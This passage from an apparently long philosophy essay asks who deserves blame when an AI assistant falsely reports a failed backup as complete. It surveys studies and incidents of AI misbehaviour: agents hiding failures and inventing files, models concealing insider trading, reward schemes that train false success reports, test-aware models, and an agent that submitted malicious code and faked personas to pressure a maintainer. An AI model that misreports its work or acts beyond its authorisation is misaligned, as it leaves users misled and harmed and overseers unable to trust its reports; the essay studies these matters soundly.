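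Shkolnikov tested two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, whose published weights let him read the probabilities of true and false answers before sampling picked one. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about a twenty-line equipment log. Sampling sometimes produced a false answer even when the model gave the true one a higher probability. The usual sampling settings allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, but in those cases about one answer in five was false. An assistant could misreport a backup log through the same kind of chance.

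A second experiment shows that a model's later account of itself proves little. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, and so the same internal state, so the runs could not have held different choices. Yet when he asked the models which option they had chosen, they named one, and their answers were spread across the ten. When he gave them a secret choice beforehand, they put about 99.9% of the probability on it. They also explained choices that came from sampling. So if the bookkeeper asks the assistant why it misled her and it answers that it didn't want to worry her, she learns very little about what produced the report.

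The result that matters most for blame comes from a stock-trading scenario. The prompt casts the model as Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. Alpha then has to say whether inside information reached it. Shkolnikov varied whether Amy, the manager asking, already knew about the tip, and arranged that the answer would make no difference to the profits. When Amy didn't know, concealment became more likely:

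| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Negative | 8 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The effect depends heavily on wording, and a follow-up on how the prompt described Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. Still, the result is causal evidence that the models' preference for concealment depended partly on whether the answer could mislead her. That dependence would make concealment unlike a seizure, which happens regardless of what bystanders know.

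It is less clear whether the models were pursuing an objective. Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximise returns, then varied whether concealment saved the profits or forfeited them. A model pursuing that objective should conceal less when concealment loses money. But under positive wording, the instruction raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the profits, and still raised it by 3 points when concealment forfeited them. Qwen's preference rose by 9 and 4 points. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models failed checks on whether they had registered the payoffs.

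In the last experiment, he compared a prompt that gave Alpha a motive to hide the tip with one that also supplied the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The models could have worked out the tactic from the motive, but mostly didn't. Even unprompted concealment wouldn't show that a model had invented the strategy, since the model could have learned it from its training data.

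Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that shows a deceptive objective to be the model's own. The prompt, the training and the software that repeatedly calls the model already explain the behaviour, so the behaviour can't show that the model also has an objective of its own. He applies this reasoning even to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their intended isolation and broke into another organisation's systems. He calls the incident strong evidence of capability and of a control risk, but not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the task prompt had supplied the objective.

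Shkolnikov's experiments cover only two models, and other researchers may find better tests. The standard is also a problem, because people get their objectives from their genes, upbringing and employers, and this doesn't usually excuse them. His own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside, so he can't be saying that a borrowed objective rules out deceit. A salesman who lies to meet his manager's sales target is to blame because he could have seen that the target was a bad reason to lie and refused. Someone whose captors had brainwashed him into lying might not be to blame. To blame the assistant, one would have to show that it could question the objective its training gave it.

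### Feeling and understanding

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. By sentience she means the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity and betray their friends without ever feeling sympathy or guilt. She thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, and that moral zombies cannot be moral agents either.

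Her reason is that moral agents act on what matters to them. A robot might offer to carry someone's heavy shopping, but it would treat the person's aching arms as an instruction rather than a reason to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. On this argument, moral agency requires a demanding kind of knowledge. The assistant may represent that the copying failed, and even that the bookkeeper is about to wipe her laptop, without understanding why losing her clients' files would be bad for her. The agent needn't have felt every kind of pain. As *Moral Zombies* (Barrow, 2022) summarises the argument, people who have never given birth can still sympathise with the pain of childbirth, because they know what pain is.

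Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it. That claim has become harder to defend now that people change what language models write by arguing with them. She could reply that the argument is just more input, but then she would have to explain what turns an input into a reason. If she says that feeling does, she is assuming what she set out to show.

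Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes the opposite view. She argues that a being without consciousness could act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. For example, someone who believes that Switzerland is a country, and packs her passport accordingly, needn't feel anything in believing it. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard needn't feel the wanting either. Semler accepts that a moral agent's information must be available for memory and reasoning, but holds that a being could meet this condition and still feel nothing.

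The examples show that a particular belief or desire can be unfelt. But they all involve people who have feelings, and the teacher wants the marker because she wants to share what she knows. Véliz could accept all the examples and still say that someone who has never cared about anything has no reason to want a marker. Semler says the teacher's desire to share her knowledge needn't involve any feeling either. Neither can settle the matter by citing a moral agent known to have no feelings, since every uncontested moral agent is human.

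Barrow raises the practical worry that people might misjudge whether something is sentient, because nobody can observe sentience from outside. Véliz answers that nobody can prove rocks don't feel, either, and that the burden of proof falls on those who say algorithms do. Barrow objects that algorithms, unlike rocks, affect the world independently of their designers. That makes a mistake more serious, but it isn't evidence that algorithms feel anything.

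### Companies as moral agents

People often blame companies, though few suppose that companies have experiences. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that operated it, but no individual's legal responsibility seemed adequate to the disaster. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap, and that AI systems could in principle be responsible in the same way.

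List sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible. It must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements, have the information it needs to make them, and have control over its choice. He doesn't infer that a machine is responsible merely because it would be convenient to have someone to blame. A hurricane may cause terrible damage for which no human is responsible, but the hurricane isn't responsible either. A well-run company can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments. When people challenge its decisions with moral reasons, it can answer with reasons of its own, an ability that Philip Pettit calls being "conversable". List thinks consciousness matters for whether something has moral importance of its own, but not for whether it can be responsible.

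The obvious difficulty is that companies consist of people, and a compliance department understands a complaint because its staff do. List replies that the company as a whole must be able to respond to reasons, and that something other than human members might provide the same ability. That may be true, but the example of companies can't establish it, because every company that responds to reasons has conscious people in it. The example does undermine the simpler claim that a responsible agent must itself be conscious.

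By List's conditions, the backup assistant does fairly well on information, since it had the log. It also had minimal control, because it could have reported the error. It does badly on moral judgement. List requires moral judgements to guide what the system does, and an assistant that kept reporting success after failed backups would fail that test, even though it could no doubt explain sensibly why false reports are wrong. List would let regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to bear responsibility or legal representatives took on full responsibility for it, but a bookkeeper's laptop is probably not such a setting.

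### Remorse and punishment

Sparrow objects that nothing deserves blame unless punishment could make it suffer, an objection that doesn't rely on control or knowledge. People who punished an innocent machine would feel no remorse, and neither would a guilty machine like one of Véliz's zombies. The assistant will apologise as often as the bookkeeper likes, but an apology normally matters because it is hard for the person to make.

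Companies are a problem for Sparrow as well. When a court fines a company or a regulator takes away its licence, people think the company deserved it, even though the company itself felt nothing. Sparrow could answer that the punishment works through the shareholders and staff, who do suffer. If so, a language model is a worse candidate for punishment than a company, because nobody inside it can feel the loss. It may also be unclear what to punish. A commenter on the forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that language models can't make amends or bear penalties, and that they don't persist as a single coherent thing. Thousands of other customers may be using the same underlying model at the same time as the bookkeeper.

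Still, people can blame without wanting punishment. The bookkeeper may just want someone to admit that she deserved better. Sparrow's argument is strongest where blame includes a demand for retribution, as it does after a war crime, and weaker where it means resentment or lost trust.

### Useful blame and deserved blame

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, largely agree with Sparrow that blame can't give a machine what it deserves. Blame harms people by causing painful feelings or frustrating their desires, and Altehenger and Menges doubt that it does either to present or near-future systems. But they think retribution was never a good purpose for blame, and that blame has other purposes. It can change future behaviour, start a conversation about what went wrong, protest against mistreatment, signal what the blamer stands for, and help people decide how to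 treat the wrongdoer. If blaming machines serves enough of these purposes, people have some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Several of blame's purposes don't require the target to understand anything. Altehenger and Menges imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes a quick journey over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who protest against the car assert that their safety matters, and anyone who hears them learns something about their values. People similarly condemn long-dead slaveholders, who will never hear of it. But this comparison is limited, because the slaveholders were moral agents when they did wrong and the car may never have been one. The protest may really concern the people who set the car's priorities.

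Changing behaviour is the purpose of blame that best fits machines. Altehenger and Menges suggest that a system could learn from angry reactions without a human's weakness of will or urge to blame someone else. In the backup case, however, bookkeepers will blame the assistant only for false reports that they discover. If the designer trains the assistant on their complaints, it may learn to avoid falsehoods that users soon detect and continue to produce the others.

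Altehenger and Menges leave open whether a machine could be blameworthy, but argue that it may not matter much. Blaming an innocent person is unfair because blame hurts, so if blame doesn't hurt a machine, blaming it isn't unfair in that way. They admit that blaming a machine may divert attention from a guilty designer, but reply that sometimes no human is guilty, and that sometimes a victim needs support immediately when the culprit isn't available. This is a reasonable defence of blaming a machine, but it doesn't fill the responsibility gap, because a target that is useful to blame may still not deserve it. The bookkeeper who stops relying on the assistant and warns her colleagues gets most of these benefits whether or not she thinks it did anything wrong.

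### Present systems and possible ones

These writers disagree more about what machines could become than about what they are now.

| | Systems that exist now | Any possible machine |
|---|---|---|
| Keshet | Not responsible | The argument covers only systems that generate output by next-token prediction and sampling |
| Véliz | Not moral agents, since nothing suggests that they feel | Would have to be sentient, which may require a biological body |
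| Sparrow | Not responsible | Doubts that any machine will ever be a fitting object of punishment |
| List | Don't yet meet the conditions | Could meet them, whatever they are made of |
| Semler | Not moral agents | Could be moral agents without being conscious |

In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, which Véliz co-supervised, Semler (2025) argues that existing systems can't act intentionally because they lack mental states, and that they show only minimal moral competence. She also distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can be responsible for them. A future assistant might belong only to the first group. Its lie would then be a wrong, not just a malfunction, but the assistant wouldn't be to blame for it.

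If the bookkeeper's assistant misread the log just once, there is little to blame it for on any of these views. Even a human assistant would have been careless at most. The case is harder if training rewarded reports of success, true or false. Suppose investigators find that an internal state tracks the failed copy, and that the assistant reports success less often to users who have already read the log. The comparison with a seizure would no longer fit, and the bookkeeper could reasonably say that the assistant had deceived her, not just made a mistake. To blame it, she would also need evidence that it could recognise the deception as wrong and refuse to go along with it. Nobody has produced such evidence for an existing system. The more clearly the investigators traced the false report to training, the more she would want to know why the designer had rewarded reports of success without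 checking whether they were true.

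## Can the designers be blamed?

Designers whose assistant has misled someone can offer two excuses, one for each condition of blame. They can say they had no control over what it wrote, because it picked up the habit of false reporting during training and nobody put the habit there. They can also say they couldn't have foreseen it. How good these excuses are depends on what happens in training and what designers learn from it.

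### How a model learns to report success

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant learned to say that backups were complete whether or not they were. No engineer has to write that rule. It can arise as follows:

1. The designer trains a model to predict text that people have written, which includes plenty of false assurances. As Bertina and Shakeri point out, this stage rewards a match with the data, whether or not the data are true.
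2. The designer gives the model practice tasks, such as copying files, and a grader (a person or another model) scores the results.
3. The grader mostly reads the final report, because checking the full record of what the assistant did takes much longer.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the copying worked, a report of success is true and scores well. If it failed, a false report of success still looks like good work, while an honest report looks like a failure.
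5. The model therefore learns to report success, and it does so on new tasks as well.

Chen, Fang and colleagues call these three influences data imitation, reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization. A reward is misspecified when the score measures something other than what the designer wants. A goal misgeneralizes when the model applies the wrong lesson in new situations, such as "make the user think the work is done" instead of "do the work".

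Some invented numbers show how little it takes. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a report of success and 0.4 for an honest report of failure. She opens the log in a fraction *c* of cases, and a false report that she catches scores −1. When the copying has failed, the expected scores are:

- Honest report: 0.4
- False report: (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−1) = 1 − 2*c*

The false report scores better whenever *c* is below 0.3. A grader who opens one log in ten is therefore training the assistant to mislead people, even though she punishes every false report she finds. If a false report she caught scored −10, opening one log in eighteen would be enough for the honest report to score better. The designer either chooses how often logs are opened and how reports are scored, or chooses not to think about it.

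### Agents that hide failure

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a file reader or a web search. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit failure to the people they work for. "Upward" refers to subordinates who hide bad news from their superiors. The definition compares two verdicts on the same task:

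Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(record of what happened, goal)

Here Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the backup case, the left side is 1, because the assistant's message describes a finished backup, and the right side is 0.

Guo and colleagues designed 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics so that the agents couldn't complete them as asked. The requests were harmless, and nobody told the agents to lie or gave them a reason to. The table shows how often eleven models hid the problem.

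| What was wrong | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file didn't contain the answer | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name lay beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| The agent had no tool for downloading the file | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek V3.1) |
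| The file to download didn't exist | About 60% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (a version of DeepSeek V3.1) |

The figures in the third row count only cases in which the agent answered from the wrong file without saying so. In the last row, in about 45% of cases, agents made up the missing file, which was sometimes a medical record, and saved it under the name the user had asked for without any hint that it was invented.

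In some cases, the agents clearly weren't just mistaken. One agent was looking for a dose of the drug Xarelto and noted in its own record that it had found none, but it then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation. This is closer to the assistant that reports success whatever is in the log than to the one that misread the log once.

The study has weaknesses. GPT-5 graded all the answers, including its own, and helped write the tasks. Since every task was broken, the percentages don't show how often ordinary users receive a false report. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Guo and colleagues suspect that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat error messages as minor glitches, but they didn't train any models to test this.

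The researchers tested some remedies on three of the worst models. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem reduced the share of failures they hid from 63.8% to 25.0% in one model, 83.3% to 50.0% in another and 77.5% to 30.0% in the third. The paper's abstract calls the gains from prompting limited, which understates them, but most employers would still not tolerate even the lowest of these rates in an employee.

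Many of the reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, and removing that requirement reduced hiding by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Deployers often require fixed formats so that other software can read the answer. The company that sells the accounting software may therefore have made false reports more likely without changing the model.

### The excuse from lack of control

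The control condition depends on whether someone could have prevented the words on the bookkeeper's screen. A designer has several chances to do so, even though nobody at the designer's office chose those words.

Designers can first try to reduce deception during training. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, tried to train covert behaviour out of two OpenAI models. They taught the models to reason about written rules against covert action before doing anything. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. However, the models often reasoned that they might be taking a test, and this awareness made covert actions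 less likely, so the true improvement in ordinary use may be smaller.

Designers can change how often a model deceives people, but they can't stop it altogether. People often deserve blame for how they use this kind of partial control. A surgeon, for example, can be blamed for not washing her hands, even though washing them wouldn't prevent every infection.

The designer can also decide not to release a model. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on "how it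 communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done", so deception was one of two stated reasons. The press reports give no rates for these failures, so outsiders can't judge how bad the model was or what standard OpenAI requires for release.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI still has to investigate what caused the regression. This counts against one version of the excuse, because a company doesn't have to understand why a model misreports its work, or be able to fix the problem, to keep the model from the public. Matthias would reply that society can't do without learning machines, but that doesn't justify releasing this model right away, since society could evidently wait for it.

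Control continues after release, and Voinea, Register and colleagues build their argument on this in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026). The title alludes to Goethe's novel about young Werther, whose suicide some readers were thought to have imitated. They compare novelists, makers of video games and companies that run chatbots, and ask who is responsible when users harm themselves or others. The argument runs roughly as follows:

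1. Someone who makes a thing is responsible for the harm it contributes to if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps to reduce it.
2. AI companies can monitor conversations, so they can foresee general categories of harm, though not which user will suffer it.
3. They can change their chatbots at any time after release.
4. They also design chatbots in ways that make some harms more likely, for example by having them express affection in what looks like an ordinary messaging app.
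5. They can therefore be responsible for harms in those categories, even if they intended none of them and couldn't predict what a chatbot would say.

Once readers had Goethe's book, he couldn't see how they were reacting to it or change their copies. Game companies have more control, since they can watch how people play and change the rules. Chatbot companies have the most information about individual users. When Replika's companion chatbots sexually harassed users, the company changed them to reduce erotic role play.

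The argument is convincing for companies that run their own chatbots and can see the harm. It is weaker for designers that publish a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, because anyone can download and run the model, and the designer can't monitor or recall the copies. Like Goethe, the designer loses control at release, which is a reason to take more care beforehand.

Monitoring also works less well for deception than for the harms that Voinea and colleagues have in mind. A user in despair often says so, but the bookkeeper thanked her assistant and closed the window, so the conversation looked like a success in the company's data. Someone would have had to compare the report with the backup log to find that it was false. Software can do this, but the log may be on the deployer's system or the customer's laptop, where the designer can't see it without intruding on her privacy. The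 deployer is in a better position to check because it built the tool that writes the log.

Voinea and colleagues ask whether a company took reasonable steps to prevent harm, including withdrawing the product if grave harms kept recurring. They don't claim that it must prevent every harm. Having control makes the company a candidate for blame, but the bookkeeper still needs to show that the company used that control badly.

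### The excuse from lack of foresight

Suppose an assistant gives one false report in every 1,000 tasks, and its users give it 10 million tasks a day. The designer should expect this many false reports each day:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000

If the reports are independent, the standard deviation is about 100, so the daily total of false reports will almost always fall between 9,700 and 10,300. In practice, one flaw may produce many false reports at once, which would make the total vary more without changing the expected number. The designer can predict the daily total quite well but can't predict any individual false report.

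An assistant need not be unusually bad to hide one failure per 1,000 tasks. That would happen if its tools failed once in 500 tasks and it hid half of the failures. In each of Guo and colleagues' five sets of tasks, the average model hid more than half of the failures.

The designer in this example knows that the system will sometimes deceive people, but doesn't know that it will deceive this bookkeeper on this occasion. Matthias's argument depends on treating the second kind of knowledge as the one that matters, which is why he could dismiss a manufacturer's knowledge of its elevators' overall performance.

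But blame doesn't generally require foreseeing the particular case, as the restaurant with the bad oysters showed, and this holds even for deliberate deception. A grocer who puts a false label of origin on his honey deceives whoever reads it, and not knowing who would buy the jar is no defence. The designer, unlike the grocer, doesn't wish to deceive anyone. That is a reason not to call the designer a liar, but it is unrelated to whether the designer could have foreseen who would be deceived.

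Foreseeing that this kind of deception will happen isn't enough to make the designer blameworthy either. A road builder can estimate how many people will die on a new road, but people don't blame him if the risk is worth taking and he has done what he reasonably could to reduce it. But that foresight does make the designer answerable for its policy. The designer can't step in to warn this bookkeeper, but it can lower the rate of deception, warn everybody, restrict what customers use the assistant for, or withhold the assistant.

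The more specifically a designer can describe the kind of failure, the weaker its excuse. A designer who knows only that the model sometimes writes false things, which is true of every language model, can do little more than print a disclaimer. But if the designer knows that the model reports success after a file operation fails, an engineer can test for that and fix it. Since Guo and colleagues published their results in December 2025, designers of agents can hardly say that nobody warned them about hidden failures.

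Some deceptions surprise even specialists. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes one that AISI caused by accident in July 2026. It was running a cybersecurity challenge on seven models, 122 times in all, with open internet access and some safeguards turned off. In ten of the runs, agents did things to real people and organisations that nobody had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

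In the most serious case, an agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The account that had submitted it argued with the student, kept urging the maintainer to accept the change, and claimed that the harmful part was left over from private testing. A second account then posed as an ordinary user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. The student didn't know that the same agent ran both accounts, and he began to doubt his conclusion until he ran the code in isolation and confirmed it. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

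Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, and says it was more extensive and severe than AISI had expected. It isn't clear whether the agent thought the maintainer was a real person or part of the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route.

AISI could therefore say, with some justification, that it hadn't foreseen even the kind of thing that happened, but it doesn't rely on that excuse. It had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models trained to behave well. The next organisation to run such a test will find it harder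 to claim surprise because there is now a precedent. People stopped excusing programmers whose worms spread too fast for the same reason.

### Blame for an earlier choice

By the time the assistant wrote to the bookkeeper, the designer could do nothing about it. Philosophers have a standard approach to such cases, called tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame him for the crash because they trace it to his earlier decision to drink before driving. He had control then, and he could have foreseen that he might crash.

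Tracing applies naturally to training. An engineer who decides that graders will read only final reports controls that decision, even if she has no control over a conversation a year later. If she is to blame for the false report, it is because of that decision, so her blame depends on what she could have foreseen when she made it.

Philosophers have also attacked tracing on this point. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas imagines Jeff, who as a teenager deliberately makes himself obnoxious in order to be popular. Years later, Jeff is a manager whose nastiness comes naturally, and he lays off his staff with casual cruelty. It seems right to blame him, but at fifteen he couldn't have foreseen the layoffs. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Jeff only needed to be able to foresee that becoming obnoxious would lead him to treat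 some people badly at some point.

Their reply, that it is enough to foresee the kind of outcome, applies better to the engineer than to Jeff. Fifteen-year-olds are poor judges of how their characters will turn out, whereas a professional engineer can consult published research and test the model before anyone uses it. She couldn't have foreseen the bookkeeper's lost files, but she could have foreseen that scoring reports without checking them might produce an assistant that reports whatever scores well.

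But the harm can't be traced to an earlier fault if the engineer's choice was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Early chatbot designers may have been in this position for some kinds of falsehood, though probably not for long after the first complaints.

### Negligence

A drunk driver usually knows that he is taking a risk, but the engineer may never have thought about false reports. In that case, any fault of hers is negligence, a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in her position.

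Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone can deserve blame for negligence, since a negligent person doesn't notice the risk and people can't decide to respond to something they haven't noticed. Gideon Rosen argues that someone who acts wrongly from ignorance is to blame only if the ignorance itself comes from an earlier wrong they committed knowingly. On his view very few careless people are blameworthy, because most of them never knowingly did wrong at any stage. Other philosophers hold that failing to notice can itself show too little concern for others. If a man forgets to collect his daughter from school because he is engrossed in a game, it seems reasonable for her to resent it, even though he didn't decide to leave her there.

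The puzzle matters less for companies whose job is to look for problems. A firm that sells an assistant to bookkeepers is asking them to rely on it, and the firm can't excuse itself by saying it didn't think about their needs. Voinea and colleagues use a similar standard when they ask what a reasonably prudent person could foresee and prevent.

How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, and how hard it is to avoid. In the earlier example of 10,000 false reports a day, if one in a hundred led someone to delete their only copy of something, that would affect 100 people a day. If a few lines of code could compare each report with the log, omitting that check would be negligent by almost any standard. If the only remedy were to have a human expert read every log, negligence would be less obvious, and a clear warning beside each report to keep the originals might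 be enough.

### The work of many people

The work attributed so far to "the designer" is divided among many people. One team writes the instructions for graders, and hundreds of graders follow them. Other people choose the tests, set the release date, build the accounting product and decide on the format of its messages. This is known as the problem of many hands, and it affects both excuses.

The first condition for blame is control. Suppose four employees each run a different check, and each check has a 90% chance of exposing the AI's habit of making false reports. If all four run their checks, the chance of missing the habit is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If one employee skips hers, the chance rises only to 0.1%, and she can truthfully say that she added very little risk. But if all four reason this way and skip their checks, the habit is certain to go undetected. Skipping one check makes little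 difference only if the others are run, and no employee is entitled to rely on the others' checks while skipping her own.

Blame is harder to assign when knowledge is divided among several people. A grader may know that she rewards cheerful reports without knowing that some are false. A tester may know that the model hides failures without knowing that a deployer plans to sell it for running backups. The deployer's product manager knows about the backups but may never have seen the test results. Together they know enough to foresee this kind of harm, but perhaps no single person does.

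When the relevant information is spread among several people, there may sometimes be a responsibility gap. More often, somebody had the task of putting the information together and did it badly, or a manager should have given somebody that task. A company that collects a tester's warning and never sends it to its customers has itself caused the ignorance that results. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision shows that an AI company can get such information to the right people. Test results reached people with the authority to stop a release, and they stopped it. Where a company has such people, they can't easily excuse themselves by saying they had only part of the information.

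People also deserve different amounts of blame. A grader who followed her instructions for an hourly wage may deserve none, but the people who wrote those instructions deserve more, since they could see how thousands of graders would apply them.

### Designed in, tolerated or resisted

Blame also depends on what the designers were trying to do about deception, which can differ greatly between companies whose assistants produce identical false reports.

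Sometimes designers intend the deception. If a shop instructs its AI assistant to tell every customer that only two items are left in stock, someone intends the customers to believe a falsehood, and there is no responsibility gap. Companion chatbots are a less clear case. Voinea and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user "I missed you so much" after a day's silence. They think companies deliberately engineer such features to keep people engaged, but also that most users know they are playing a game of make-believe. A user who knows this isn't deceived. But a company that makes the game hard to tell from reality, and profits when lonely people mistake it for reality, comes close to intending the false belief.

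More often, designers tolerate deception that they didn't ask for. Suppose tests show that the assistant reports success after failed backups, but the company releases it anyway because the fix would make it slower or less pleasant to use. Nobody wants the bookkeeper to lose her files, but the people responsible knew that users like her would and accepted it, which is worse than negligence. Companies have a commercial temptation to make this choice. Digital Trends reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks that earlier models would have abandoned, but less reliable at explaining what it had done.

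Finally, designers may resist deception without fully succeeding. Guo and colleagues found in GPT-5's documentation that OpenAI had trained the model specifically to deceive less. The model never hid that a file it was supposed to download didn't exist, but when its tool for reading files was broken, it hid the failure 62.5% of the time. Whether such a company deserves blame depends on whether it knew how much deception remained and whether releasing the model was reasonable given that. A company can also go from resisting deception to tolerating it without changing the model, by learning of the remaining deception and leaving it alone.

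When designers train a model against deception but penalise only the false reports that graders catch, the model may learn to avoid getting caught. Chen and colleagues warn that current methods can lead models to optimise for appearing aligned with their designers' wishes rather than for being aligned. A designer that measures its success with the same tests it used in training has again rewarded good appearances. To show that it took proper care, the designer needs evidence from situations the model didn't train on and has no reason to recognise as tests.

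The bookkeeper has a fairly strong case against both companies if her assistant had learned to report success whether or not a task had succeeded. Errors at the end of a log are common, this kind of deception was well known, and a simple check would have caught it. Her case would be much weaker if the companies had trained the assistant against false reports, tested it on hundreds of failed backups and built in the check. She might then have nobody to blame, unless the philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist are right.

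## Arguments that there is no gap

Suppose that both companies took the precautions just described, and that the deployer's check searches the end of every log for an error. Then an overnight update to the backup program changed how it records errors, so the check missed one and the assistant told the bookkeeper that her backup was complete. If this is a responsibility gap, her loss warrants blame but nobody deserves it. Several philosophers reply that either the loss doesn't warrant blame or somebody does deserve it.

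### Accident or negligence

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps. Sometimes what happened was merely an accident. In other cases a human being is to blame indirectly, like the drunk driver who can no longer brake, and philosophers have given up the search too early. If nobody wanted the harm, indirect blame will usually be blame for negligence, so the argument comes to this:

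1. Either someone failed to take proper care, or nobody did.
2. If someone did, that person is blameworthy.
3. If nobody did, the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting.
4. So there is never a case in which blame is fitting and nobody deserves it.

Apparent accidents do often turn out on inspection to be negligence. A check that searches for errors will pass any log whose errors it doesn't recognise. If the deployer's check had looked for an explicit statement of success instead, the update would have done no harm, and a competent programmer might have thought of that. But if the deployer had thought of it and the update had defeated that check too, negligence would be harder to find. At some point the companies have done enough that the loss counts as an accident.

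Sebastian Köhler seems willing to accept this result. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's *Responsibility Before Freedom* (2023), he compares using autonomous machines to using trained dogs and sets the hard cases aside as accidents. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp similarly claim that harms count as accidents when the machine's risks are low enough for society to tolerate. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong. This is true, but the employee is a moral agent and the assistant probably isn't. A low error rate wouldn't excuse a liar, but it is good evidence that the system's builders took care.

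A better objection is that some of these cases aren't well described as accidents. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) says that a gap arises when something that can make decisions but isn't a moral agent performs an act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would have been. A flood doesn't meet this definition because it can't make decisions. An AI assistant that reports success when its log records a failure may well meet it, since people would normally hold a human assistant responsible for that. Himmelreich admits that his definition also covers animals, which makes him hesitate over whether gaps are a problem in themselves. People would blame a guest for eating the wedding cake, but they aren't troubled if a dog eats it and nobody is to blame.

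Oimann and Tollon observe in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate over responsibility gaps has mostly been about autonomous weapons and vehicles. In a crash there is one event to classify, but two things happened to the bookkeeper. The assistant falsely assured her that her files were safe, and then she lost them. If the companies were careful, the loss is an accident, just as it would be if lightning had struck the laptop, but a lightning strike would not have involved a false assurance.

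The false statement also seems to be an accident, like the wrong time on a stopped clock, if the assistant misread the log. "Accident" seems less apt if the assistant had a tendency to report success that the designer's best efforts failed to remove. In that case the assistant made the statement because training had favoured words that people believe, so it was no coincidence that the user believed it. Still, a deception like this can happen without anyone being to blame. Some orchids imitate female wasps so well that males try to mate with them, and nobody has wronged the wasps. The dilemma therefore holds up as an argument about whether any human is to blame, but it doesn't show that being misled by an assistant is the same kind of event as losing files to lightning.

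### Answering for what one delegates

People who delegate a task usually remain responsible for it. Köhler suggests that responsibility for what AI systems do comes from using certain kinds of agents as instruments. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) develops a fuller account based on delegation, in which those who decide to delegate are the principals and the machine is their proxy.

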